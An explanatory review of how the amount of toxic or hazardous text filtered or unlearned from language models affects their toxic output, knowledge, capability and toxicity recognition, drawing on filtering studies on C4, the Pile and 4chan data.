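# How the amount of data or knowledge removed from AI models affects their safety, capability and robustness

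## What is removed, and how can the amount be measured?

A large language model learns to write by predicting text, most of which comes from the web. That text includes insults, pornography, extremist tracts and technical detail that would help someone build a weapon, and a model trained on it can reproduce it. Developers remove some of this material, either from the text before training or from the model afterwards, hoping to make the model safer. Deciding how much to remove is harder than deciding whether to remove anything. Removing a little may leave most of the danger in place, but removing a lot may also remove ordinary virology or frank discussion of racism, and may even leave the model unable to recognize harmful requests.

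Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest, the model works through an enormous corpus and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to get better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Post-training then uses shorter rounds on much less data to shape behaviour, for instance by teaching the model to follow instructions or refuse some of them. Teaching a model to refuse mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights, so developers often try to limit the knowledge itself as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering sexually explicit content and sensitive personal data out of the pretraining corpus, then running separate post-training for safety. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance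 research group GovAI, lists pretraining data filtering and post-training techniques as the safeguards in current use that act on the model itself.

### Filtering, unlearning and demographic pruning

Filtering removes whole documents, or single tokens inside them, before the model learns from them. To try removing a different amount, a developer has to pretrain another model.

Unlearning changes the weights of a finished model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The developer names a forget domain (the subject the model is meant not to know) and a retain domain (everything it is meant to keep). Some methods train the model in reverse on text from the forget domain, while others locate the knowledge inside the network and disturb it there. In unlearning, the dose is the number and size of the updates, together with how much weight forgetting gets against retaining. Any ability in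 the retain domain that the model loses in the process is called collateral loss, a term that also applies to filtering. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, classes both filtering and unlearning as "capability limitation" because both aim to produce a model that lacks the dangerous ability.

Demographic pruning is the deliberate removal of training examples according to the group they come from or describe, usually to make a model fairer. For example, a developer might delete examples from an over-represented group until all groups are equal in number. The dose is then the share of that group's examples removed. Ordinary filters can have a similar effect by accident, but the term "demographic pruning" covers only intentional removal. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) cites an audit of one widely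 used web corpus that found little English text from American minority communities left after filtering.

Removal can target knowledge or a propensity, which is a tendency to behave in some way. The steps for culturing a pathogen are knowledge, and a model without them has to get them from somewhere else. A habit of insulting people is a propensity and does not consist of particular facts. There is no reason to expect the same amount of removal to work equally well on both.

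### How a filter decides what goes

A billion documents are too many for people to read, so developers filter them with a classifier, a program that scores each document by how likely it is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold and removes everything that scores above it, so a lower threshold removes more. Longpre and colleagues scored web text with the Perspective API, a service trained on online comments that people had labeled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. On its scale of 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.95 removed 2% of the corpus, 0.7 removed 14%, and 0.3 removed 39%.

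These numbers apply to one classifier on one corpus. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.939 for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which shouldn't be treated as removing nearly the same amount as 0.95 on Perspective. The amount removed can also change while the threshold stays the same. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) first checks each document against a list of keywords from dangerous biology, then passes those with two or more hits to a classifier for a second check. Switching the classifier off makes the filter stricter, because it then removes every document with two or more hits.

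Two measures describe how well a filter does its job. Recall is the share of the harmful text that the filter catches. Precision is the share of what it removes that really is harmful. The harmful text still in the corpus afterwards is the residual. If a corpus holds $H$ hazardous documents, and a filter has recall $r$ and precision $p$, then

$$\text{documents removed} = \frac{rH}{p}, \qquad \text{residual} = (1-r)H.$$

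Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous, and run a loose and a strict filter over it.

| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 95% |
| Precision | 80% | 20% |
| Hazardous documents caught | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| Documents removed in all | 7,500 | 47,500 |
| Harmless documents lost | 1,500 | 38,000 |
| Residual (hazardous documents left) | 4,000 | 500 |
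| Share of the corpus removed | 0.75% | 4.75% |
| Hazardous share of what remains | 0.40% | 0.05% |

The strict filter removes about six times as much text as the loose one, misses one-eighth as many hazardous documents, and loses 25 times as many harmless ones. Of the 40,000 additional documents it removes, 3,500 are hazardous, a precision of under 9%, compared with 20% for the strict filter overall.

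So "share removed" and "residual" are different doses, and neither can replace the other. The residual does not depend on precision. A better classifier, with 95% recall and 80% precision, would also leave 500 hazardous documents but would remove only 11,875 documents in total. Deleting 47,500 documents at random would match the strict filter's share removed but leave 9,525 of the 10,000 hazardous documents.

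Losing harmless documents also does more damage than the total suggests, because a classifier's mistakes tend to fall close to its target. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 38,000 documents out of 990,000. If the corpus held 50,000 ordinary biology documents and all the mistakes came from among them, about three-quarters of those documents would be gone.

Real classifiers similarly trade recall against precision. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and ranked documents by how medical they were. Selecting the top-scoring documents, up to 5% of the corpus's tokens, gave 94% precision but only 51% recall. Selecting 20% of tokens raised recall to 99% but cut precision to 45%. A common compromise, the threshold that maximises F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), would have left 15% of the medical documents in. They chose the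 20% cut for filtering because any medical document left in stays available throughout pretraining. They used the 5% cut to pick examples to train against, where a wrongly included document would do active damage.

Precision also depends on how rare the target is. Medical text made up roughly a tenth of that corpus. If 10% of the documents in the example were hazardous instead of 1%, the strict filter's precision would rise from 20% to about 73%, even with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on harmless text. A filter's precision on a test set rich in harmful text is therefore a poor guide to its precision on the web.

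### Why the residual is hard to know

Developers always know how much data they removed, but they can only estimate how much harmful data they missed, and many do not try. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audits a safety classifier by re-annotating 975 documents that it had rated as severely harmful. Re-annotation confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign; typical false alarms were website-registration records, chemical safety data sheets and source code. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it measures the classifier's precision but not its recall. Estimating what a filter missed requires sampling the documents it kept, where harmful text is scarce. After the strict filter in the example, a reader would have to check about 1,900 documents for each hazardous one found.

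Longpre and colleagues note that they call text "toxic" if an automated classifier flagged it, whether or not a human reader would agree. A corpus described as free of toxic text may therefore still contain text that a person or another classifier would call toxic.

Even with a perfect classifier, the residual could be a count or a share. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, a study of image generators, write this out. Let $A(x_i)$ be 1 if the labeller flags training image $x_i$ and 0 if not. For a set of $N$ images, the unsafe share $p$ and the unsafe count $U$ are

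$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(x_i), \qquad U = Np.$$

(Here $p$ is a share of the data, not precision.) They call $p$ the dose, so their scale runs opposite to one that measures removal, and zero is the cleanest dataset. In most comparisons $p$ and $U$ rise and fall together. To separate their effects, the researchers kept the share fixed while changing the size of the dataset, and separately put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a large dataset and a small one. If safety depends on the count, a developer who doubles the size of a corpus has to filter it more strictly to stay equally safe, whereas the same standard is enough if safety depends on the share.

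### What a dose-response curve is

The terms "dose" and "response" come from pharmacology. According to Farinde's *Dose-Response Relationships*, a reference article for clinicians, a dose-response curve plots a drug's measured effect on the vertical axis against its dose on the horizontal axis. The curve's horizontal position shows the drug's potency, its height shows the greatest effect the drug can achieve, and its slope shows how much the effect changes with each extra unit of dose.

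Drug developers draw dose-response curves because guessing at doses has led to bad choices. According to the US drug regulator's guideline *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (FDA, 1994), companies often first sold drugs at doses well above the point where more of the drug did any more good, sometimes with harmful results. The guideline recommends measuring wanted and unwanted effects at several doses and weighing one against the other. Two regulators could look at the same curves and reasonably choose different doses because they give the risks different weight.

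The idea of a dose that is too high also applies to AI models. Over-removal is removal past the point where a further step does more harm than good on the measures that matter, and people can disagree about which measures those are. For example, a company releasing a model's weights to the public may accept a loss in biology performance that a company selling to hospitals would not.

The analogy to drug trials is weaker in other respects. Drug doses can be compared across trials in milligrams, but the amount removed from a model has no common unit. With filtering, a researcher also can't raise the dose in the same subject, because each point on the curve is a separate model pretrained from scratch. In the FDA guideline's terms, this is a parallel design, in which groups receive different fixed doses, except that each group usually has only one member. Unlearning looks more like forced titration,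 in which every patient moves through a series of rising doses. According to the guideline, forced titration by itself cannot separate the effect of a higher dose from the effect of more time on the drug. The same problem arises when a researcher makes unlearning stronger by running it for longer.

### The shapes a curve can take

The simplest curve is proportional: each extra unit of removal buys the same improvement, or does the same damage, as the last.

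A curve that levels off gives most of its effect early. Pharmacologists often describe it with the formula

$$E(d) = E_{\max}\,\frac{d}{d_{50}+d},$$

where $d$ is the dose, $E_{\max}$ the largest possible effect and $d_{50}$ the dose that gives half of it. Suppose that filtering could lower a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge by at most 40 points, and that removing 1% of the corpus achieves half of that. The first 1% then lowers the score by 20 points, and the next three percentage points together lower it by only another 12.

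In a threshold curve (unrelated to the classifier's threshold), there is little response until the dose reaches a critical level. Collateral loss might follow this pattern if a corpus covers ordinary chemistry many times over, because the first deletions would remove only redundant material.

A U-shaped curve falls and then rises. Nutrients are the standard example, and EFSA, the European Union's food-safety agency, cites them in its *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*. Too little of a nutrient does harm, and so does too much. Removing data or knowledge would have this shape if harmful behaviour fell at first and then rose as the model lost what it needed to recognise harm.

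The choice of horizontal axis can change the shape of the curve. Suppose the harm a model does is exactly proportional to the number of hazardous documents it trained on. A plot of harm against the residual is then a straight line, but a plot against the share of the corpus removed levels off, because in the worked example the first 0.75% of the corpus takes out 6,000 hazardous documents and the next 4% takes out 3,500. The curve flattens because the classifier runs out of easy cases, not because of how the model learns. Logarithmic axes, which are common in pharmacology, also bend straight lines, as a schematic in the toxicology protocol *Collaborative study of thresholds for mutagens* shows.

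Combining curves can mislead in a similar way. If the benefit of removal levels off while the losses it causes grow in proportion to the amount removed, benefit minus losses rises to a peak and then falls, even though neither curve reverses direction. A peak at an intermediate amount is therefore not evidence that heavy removal makes a model more dangerous.

### What to measure

Five responses matter, and they need not move together.

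Harmful output is what the model produces when someone prompts it, typically the share of its answers that a classifier flags. Hazardous knowledge is what it can supply about a dangerous subject. The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is close to weapons work without being dangerous itself. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%, and raw scores understate what a removal has done. Chen and colleagues correct for this by comparing only the parts above chance:

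$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\text{accuracy after filtering} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy without filtering} - \text{chance}}.$$

By this measure, a fall from 45% to 35% means the model has lost half of its knowledge, although the score itself fell by less than a quarter.

General capability covers everything in the retain domain. Subjects close to the forget domain should be tested separately, since an average over dozens of subjects can hide a severe drop in one. Recognition is the ability to tell that a text or request is harmful. Longpre and colleagues measure it separately from toxic output, by training each model further on labelled examples and then testing how well it distinguishes offensive text from inoffensive text. Tamper resistance is how much further training it takes to restore what the developer removed. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download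 and retrain. Glarou and Jaggi measure it by counting how many tokens of medical text a model must train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does.

### What can distort the curve

Heavy filtering leaves a smaller corpus, and models trained on less text tend to be worse at most things. If a model gets worse at answering questions after 39% of its training data is removed, the cause may be the smaller corpus rather than the missing toxic text, a possibility that Longpre and colleagues raise about their own experiments. The best control would be a model trained on the same corpus with an equal amount of text removed at random. Chen and colleagues instead drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal numbers of examples.

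When there is no larger pool of data to draw on, researchers repeat some of the data they have. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the data to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens. This kept the quantity of training data equal, but the filtered models saw some of it more than once. Friedrich and colleagues added duplicates of unsafe images to reach the highest unsafe shares in their full-size dataset, so at those levels a higher share also meant more copies of each image.

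Removing a subject also changes the proportions of other subjects in the corpus. A corpus without dangerous virology has less science and proportionally more sport and cookery. In one version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents removed from the last stretch of pretraining with others that had matched the keyword list but then passed the classifier, which kept the amount of scientific text roughly constant. This is a sensible fix, but it means that this version differs from the stricter one in both what the researchers removed and what they added.

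The last problem is that pretraining is expensive, so studies test few doses and usually run each only once. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, a large number for this kind of work, and still list single-shot experiments among their limitations. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model once and repeated only the later fine-tuning. If two runs that differ only in their random seed can score half a point apart, a half-point dip in a curve is not evidence of an effect. Comparing one filtered model with one unfiltered model can show that filtering has an effect, but not the shape of the curve. The FDA guideline makes this point about drugs and recommends at least two doses besides the placebo, preferably more. Biologists often test too few doses as well. *Hormesis and Female Sex Hormones* tallied 100 experiments that gave a form of oestrogen to rats or mice, and 86 of them used a single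 dose. A U-shape is especially easy to miss because detecting one takes at least three well-placed doses.

The FDA guideline warns that differences between separate trials usually make it unsatisfactory to compare them, even though pooling studies would give more data points. For AI models, the first problem is that studies measure the amount removed differently. O'Brien and colleagues report that their keyword filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, while Glarou and Jaggi report removing 20% of tokens. Documents vary greatly in length, and the two studies filtered different subjects with different classifiers, so these percentages don't show which filter was stricter.

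## What happens as more toxic text is filtered out of the training data?

Filtering more toxic text out of the training data makes a model write less of it. Other abilities decline only slightly at first. In the most complete experiment so far, by Longpre and colleagues, the strictest filter also left the model clearly worse at telling toxic text from harmless text. It is less clear how reliable that last result is, or whether the missing toxic text caused the decline.

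### The first measurements

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, built the test that later filtering studies rely on. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective API's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations, which Perspective scores for toxicity. The main measure is the share of prompts that lead to at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that share was 88% for toxic prompts and 48% for harmless ones.

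By the same cutoff, about 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents were toxic. Gehman and colleagues trained the finished model further on non-toxic documents, and the two rates fell to 59% and 23%. They wondered whether a language model can ever fully forget toxic text it has learned from, a problem that filtering the corpus before training avoids.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each on C4, a corpus of cleaned web pages. They used the whole corpus for one model and removed progressively more toxic text for the other three.

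| Documents removed | Toxic prompts drawing toxic text | Harmless prompts drawing toxic text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% | 50.1% |
| 15% | 63% | 28% | 48.5% |
| 43% | 56% | 20% | 43.9% |
| 78% | 41% | 17% | 34.9% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can use distant context to predict a word. Removing the first 15% of documents gave more than half of the total benefit on both kinds of prompt and caused about a tenth of the total loss on LAMBADA. Further filtering gave less benefit relative to the loss. The model trained with 78% of documents removed did worse on LAMBADA than an unfiltered model less than a third its size, which scored 41.9%.

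Filtering mainly worsened the model's performance on toxic text. With the strictest filter, the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. A toxicity detector that used the model's internal representations also did slightly worse, with its F1 score falling from 0.78 to 0.73. Human raters saw almost no difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the models' writing was.

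Welbl and colleagues also tested a method that left the training data unchanged. The model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picked an acceptable one. This cut the rates to 31% for toxic prompts and 5% for harmless ones, lower than with the strictest data filter. Using both methods together cut them to 8% and 1%. Filtering the data still helped, but a developer who can screen outputs has less reason to accept the losses that come with heavy filtering. Developers can't rely on screening once the weights are public, because anyone running the model can switch it off.

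### The curve on C4

Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on two corpora, C4 and the Pile. The Pile combines 22 sources, including books, code, court filings and scientific papers. They filtered each corpus at Perspective thresholds of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and pretrained a new model on the text left at each threshold. Every model trained for the same number of steps, about 185 billion tokens, so stricter filtering reduced the variety of the text but not the amount of training.

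The toxic generation score, measured without any further training, combines three rates. The first two are how often the model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for toxic prompts and for harmless prompts, both taken from Gehman and colleagues. The third is how often it wrote toxic text after prompts about gender, race or religion.

To test how well the models could identify toxic text, the researchers fine-tuned each one separately on three labelled datasets and scored how reliably it ranked toxic text above harmless text (100 is perfect and 50 is guessing). Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes, Toxigen covers subtle hostility to minority groups, and the two rounds they used from DynaHate contain adversarial hate speech. A low score therefore means that a model had trouble learning the task even with examples. The test doesn't measure whether a model notices toxicity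 unprompted.

For question answering, they fine-tuned each model on one set of questions and tested it on more than two dozen others. All scores below are relative to the unfiltered model. For generation and identification, they are average percentage changes, so −9.0 means toxic rates fell by an average of 9% of their original level.

| Threshold | Data removed | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
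|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.3% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.1% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 14.2% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 24.2% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 39.2% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Subtracting each row from the next gives the price of each step.

| Step in threshold | Further data removed | Generation reduced by | Identification lost | Question answering lost | Identification lost per 10 points of generation |
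|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to 0.95 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 (a gain) | no benefit |
| 0.95 to 0.9 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 to 0.7 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 to 0.5 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 15.0 | 17.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Removing the 2.3% of documents that Perspective rated most likely to be toxic had no effect on toxic generation. These were not necessarily the most severe documents, because Perspective's score measures the probability that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is. Over the next four steps, each additional percentage point of data removed cut toxic generation by 3.2, 1.6, 1.1 and 1.1 points, so further filtering kept helping, but by less. Question answering declined fairly steadily. Toxicity identification changed little until the threshold dropped to 0.3, when it fell 3.4 points, nearly twice as much as in all the earlier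 steps combined. For each point of toxic generation prevented, this step reduced identification about ten times as much as the step before.

Much of the toxicity remained even with the strictest filter, which removed 39.2% of the data. The share of toxic prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 85% in the unfiltered model to 55%, and the share for harmless prompts fell from 42% to 20%. This measure understates the progress when rates are high. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a fall from 85% to 55% would mean that the chance per continuation fell from about 7% to 3%.

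### How solid is the drop in identification?

Almost all of the drop at the last step, from threshold 0.5 to 0.3, comes from one dataset, DynaHate. Scores on its two rounds fell by 4.8 and 6.3 points, while scores on Social Bias Frames and Toxigen fell by 0.4 and 0.3. Both DynaHate scores come from the same fine-tuned model, so the evidence for the steep drop is limited to a single fine-tuning of a single pretrained model.

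Longpre and colleagues report a second set of scores for unfiltered C4 alongside their experiments on text quality, which gives a rough measure of the noise. The two sets differ by up to 1.9 points on an individual test, and the DynaHate drops are well outside that range. Recalculating the strictest filter's identification score against the second baseline gives −5.1 instead of −5.2. The drop is probably real, although one unlucky fine-tuning could have exaggerated it. The earlier losses of less than a point between steps are too small to interpret individually.

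The Pile gives a flatter curve.

| Threshold | Data removed | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9% | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | −9.2 | −0.9 |
| 0.7 | 9.2% | −18.1 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 19.3% | −26.7 | −1.6 |
| 0.3 | 39.9% | −31.1 | −2.7 |

The strictest filter removed nearly the same share of both corpora, but on the Pile it reduced toxic generation about three-fifths as much as on C4 and damaged identification about half as much. Identification on the Pile did not drop suddenly at the last step, but that step removed another 20.6% of the data and reduced toxic generation by only 4.4 points. Identification fell 2.5 points for every 10-point reduction in toxic generation, close to the 2.0 on C4. For anyone who values identification, tightening the filter from 0.5 to 0.3 looks like over-removal on both corpora, because identification dropped sharply on C4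 and toxic generation fell little further on the Pile.

### Word lists and the inverse filter

Longpre and colleagues also tried a filter that deletes every document containing any word from a list of obscenities. On the Pile, it removed 29.3% of the data and reduced toxic generation by 28.0 points and toxicity identification by 1.6 points. Perspective with a threshold of 0.5 had almost the same effect on both measures but removed only 19.3% of the data. On C4, the word list removed 21.4% of the data and reduced toxic generation by 25.6 points. Perspective would reduce it by about 32 points for the same amount of data removed, based on linear interpolation between the neighbouring thresholds.

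The inverse filter removes the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06, which were 7.8% of C4. Toxicity identification rose by 1.4 points and toxic generation by 15.6. Compared with the second baseline, identification also rose, by about 1.5 points. The researchers recommend inverse filters to anyone building a toxicity detector. More generally, they advise developers to prioritize identification during pretraining and reduce toxic output later by other means.

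This may be because models learn to recognise toxicity from exposure to it, or because the documents the inverse filter removed were not worth training on. The second explanation would also account for the filter's improvement to question answering, which was 1.7 points overall and 4.9 points on academic questions, which have little to do with insults.

### Did the missing toxic text cause the losses?

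Longpre and colleagues had no control model with text removed at random, but some of their other models can partly stand in for one.

Filtering C4 for quality removes text that looks unlike Wikipedia and books. The strictest quality filter removed 54.4% of the data, yet toxicity identification improved by 1.8 points. Shrinking the corpus therefore doesn't by itself harm identification, at least when the remaining text is well written.

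Another set of comparisons comes from removing whole sources from the Pile. Taking out code and mathematics removed 19.1% of the data and raised toxicity identification by 0.2 points and toxic generation by 0.6. The toxicity filter that removed 19.3% lowered them by 1.6 and 26.7 points. The amounts removed are nearly equal, but code was unlikely to teach a model much about hate speech. Removing the Pile's general web pages, a harder test, took out 26.9% of the data. It lowered identification by 1.9 points, about as much as a toxicity filter of that strength would, but lowered toxic generation by only 2.1 points. Losing ordinary web prose can evidently reduce identification this much by itself.

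Toxicity filters remove a lot of well-written text. Highly toxic documents in C4 were 2.5 times as long as average and scored better on text quality than documents with low toxicity. In the Pile, books were both the most toxic source and one of the best written.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) later included the missing control on a much smaller scale in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, using small language models trained on 100 million words. About 3% of the sentences in the training data were toxic. Removing them made the models less prone to stereotypes and slightly less capable. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences caused the same loss of capability but not the same fall in bias. If larger models behave similarly, the drop in toxic generation comes from removing toxic text, while the drop in question answering comes from removing text of any kind. The study measured stereotyping,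 grammar and general knowledge but not the ability to identify toxic text, so how filtering affects that ability remains unsettled.

Other evidence suggests that the loss of general ability is avoidable. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, compares two toxicity filters using models with 1.2 billion parameters. The strict filter removed 29.1–34.9% of the text and the lenient one 5.5–7.3%, yet the strict filter generally led to better scores on standard tests. The corpus's developers still chose the lenient filter, to keep enough text. Unlike the filters in Longpre and colleagues' study, these deleted single sentences and kept the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar advantage in removing smaller pieces of text. Filtering tokens reduced models' medical knowledge as much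 as filtering whole documents did, with less harm to the models' other abilities.

The advantage of strict filtering in *Dolma* might not last if models were trained for much longer. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares training on an unfiltered pool of web text with training on versions put through common quality filters. With enough computing power, the unfiltered pool eventually gave better results than any filtered version. Those filters targeted language, repetition and quality, so the result may not apply to toxicity. Adding toxic text seems to have little effect on general ability. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), scores barely changed as the share of text from the forum 4chan rose.

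### One classifier for both dose and response

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to choose which documents to remove and to judge which outputs were toxic. A model's score could therefore improve because it used fewer of the words that Perspective flags, even if its outputs were no less hostile.

Welbl and colleagues, whose setup had the same weakness, checked their results with human raters, who agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But Perspective's scores became less reliable as filtering got stricter. After strong detoxification, the raters considered most of the outputs that Perspective rated very likely toxic to be harmless. Mentions of identity groups were a common source of false alarms, and 30.2% of the strictest model's outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Gehman and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores track human judgment less closely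 on machine-written text (a correlation of 0.65) than on web documents (0.83).

This matters most at the strict end of the C4 curve. Some of the 17.1 points gained in the last step may come from the model mentioning certain groups less often, which would not be a gain in safety. Only human ratings at each threshold could show how much of the gain this explains. The problem is less likely to affect the identification scores because their labels did not come from Perspective.

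Experiments on image generators partly check for circularity. Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt their cleanest dataset using stricter and different definitions of "safe", then retrained from scratch. Whichever filter they used, models trained on data with no flagged images still produced some unsafe images. They also found no systematic loss of image quality from filtering, whereas question answering steadily worsened in the C4 experiments.

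Thresholds from different studies are not comparable, even when the classifier has the same name. Perspective gave scores of 0.5 or more to 24.2% of the version of C4 that Longpre and colleagues used, but to only 0.6% of the version that Welbl and colleagues used. The figures differ partly because the standard version of C4 leaves out every page containing a word on the obscenity list, and Longpre and colleagues kept those pages. But the word list removes only 21.4% of their corpus, so even if every page it caught had scored 0.5 or more, more than 3% of the remainder would still do so. The rest of the gap may come from how the two teams scored long documents, or from changes to Perspective over time.

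Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to settle this by rerunning the scores. Later studies will need a different classifier, and their thresholds will have a different meaning.

### Harmful text and text about harm

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into three classes. "Toxic" pages promote or enable harm, "topical" pages discuss it, as news reports and health advice do, and "safe" pages do neither. The classes are meant to separate pages that share much of their vocabulary, such as one urging readers to starve themselves and one on recovering from an eating disorder. The Microsoft researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify three million pages from Common Crawl, the raw web archive behind most corpora, and from C4 and FineWeb, two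 filtered corpora built from it.

| Corpus | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

If the C4 used by Longpre and colleagues, with its obscene pages kept in, was as toxic as Common Crawl, a filter that removed 39.2% of it and caught every toxic page would have a precision of only about 10%. Most of what it removed would be neither toxic nor topical, since those pages together make up 7.5% of Common Crawl. The 10% figure is rough because the two studies define toxicity differently, and one counts pages where the other may count text. But it is consistent with the finding that strict filtering reduces a model's general ability as well as its toxic output. Low precision may also explain why models became worse at identifying toxicity, since such an imprecise filter would probably remove many of the pages that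 explain what is wrong with hateful ones.

Perspective also misses many toxic pages. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, it caught 51% of the toxic ones, with 80% precision. The GPT-4o prompt caught 79% with 87% precision, though Mendu and colleagues had refined the prompt to do well on those pages. On a separate set of short texts from OpenAI, the prompt again caught far more than Perspective (91% against 55%) but with lower precision (72% against 82%). The prompt was weakest on hate and violence, where it caught only 61% of toxic pages. Much of the confusion came from articles that report hateful remarks without endorsing them.

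A filter that removed toxic pages but kept topical ones might reduce toxic output with much smaller side effects. Mendu and colleagues have not tested this, as they left training a model on the filtered data to future work. Some indirect evidence suggests that models can still recognize a kind of text after a well-targeted filter has removed it from their training data. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, filtered models were only marginally worse at classifying text from the removed domain, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Toxicity may be different, and these classification scores do not measure how well a model can refuse requests.

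Few developers filter nearly as heavily as the strictest settings in these experiments. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on simple rules, such as blocking certain web addresses or explicit profanity, that remove only a small amount of harmful content. The case for much heavier filtering is weaker for toxicity than for dangerous science. O'Brien and colleagues point to two studies in which researchers filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text and then gave the models safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones with the same safety training.

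## Can some toxic text in training make a model easier to detoxify later?

The filtering experiments so far mostly measured toxic output straight after pretraining, but developers rarely release a model in that state. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard also measured it after detoxification. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few limits on what people post, to the training data of small models. These models were initially more toxic than a model trained without the 4chan text, but were less toxic than that model after the researchers detoxified them all in the same way. The evidence for this result is stronger than the evidence for the proposed explanation, and it is unclear how far either applies to large models.

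The researchers used Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters. They trained every model on the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, plus enough 4chan text to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the data. They trained two models at each percentage, with different random seeds. Because the amount of C4 stayed fixed, a shortage of clean text can't explain any differences between the models. However, the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens. Even the 0% models trained on some toxic text, because C4 contains some.

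### Why more toxic text might help

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, so activations further along the "toxicity" direction indicate more toxic text. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. A model has to represent far more concepts than that, so some of their directions overlap, which is known as superposition. Pushing the activations along one direction also moves them along any direction that overlaps with it, so an attempt to reduce toxicity could disturb an unrelated concept.

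Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The product $v_i \cdot v_j$ is then the cosine of the angle between two directions. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. For example, three evenly spaced lines in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to within 20 degrees of each other and the third stays as far from both as it can, the third drops to 0.17 and the other two rise to 0.94.

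The hypothesis is that rare concepts end up in the crowded parts of the space. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, gives a reason to expect this. Overlap causes errors when a feature occurs, so the same overlap adds more total error for a common feature than for a rare one. Training therefore does more to keep common features separate. If a filter makes toxicity rare by removing most examples of it, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with those of other concepts.

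To test this, the researchers trained a tiny model whose activations had only four dimensions. Its data came from three sources, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own order. They counted four features per source, or 12 in all. With 12 features in four dimensions, at least one must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more, because

$$\max_i \mathcal{E}_i \geq \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

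for $N$ features in $M$ dimensions. They then made one source rarer than the other two, training ten models on each mixture. The rare source's features were more entangled than the rest, and adding more of its data brought them down towards the average for the others, about 0.8.

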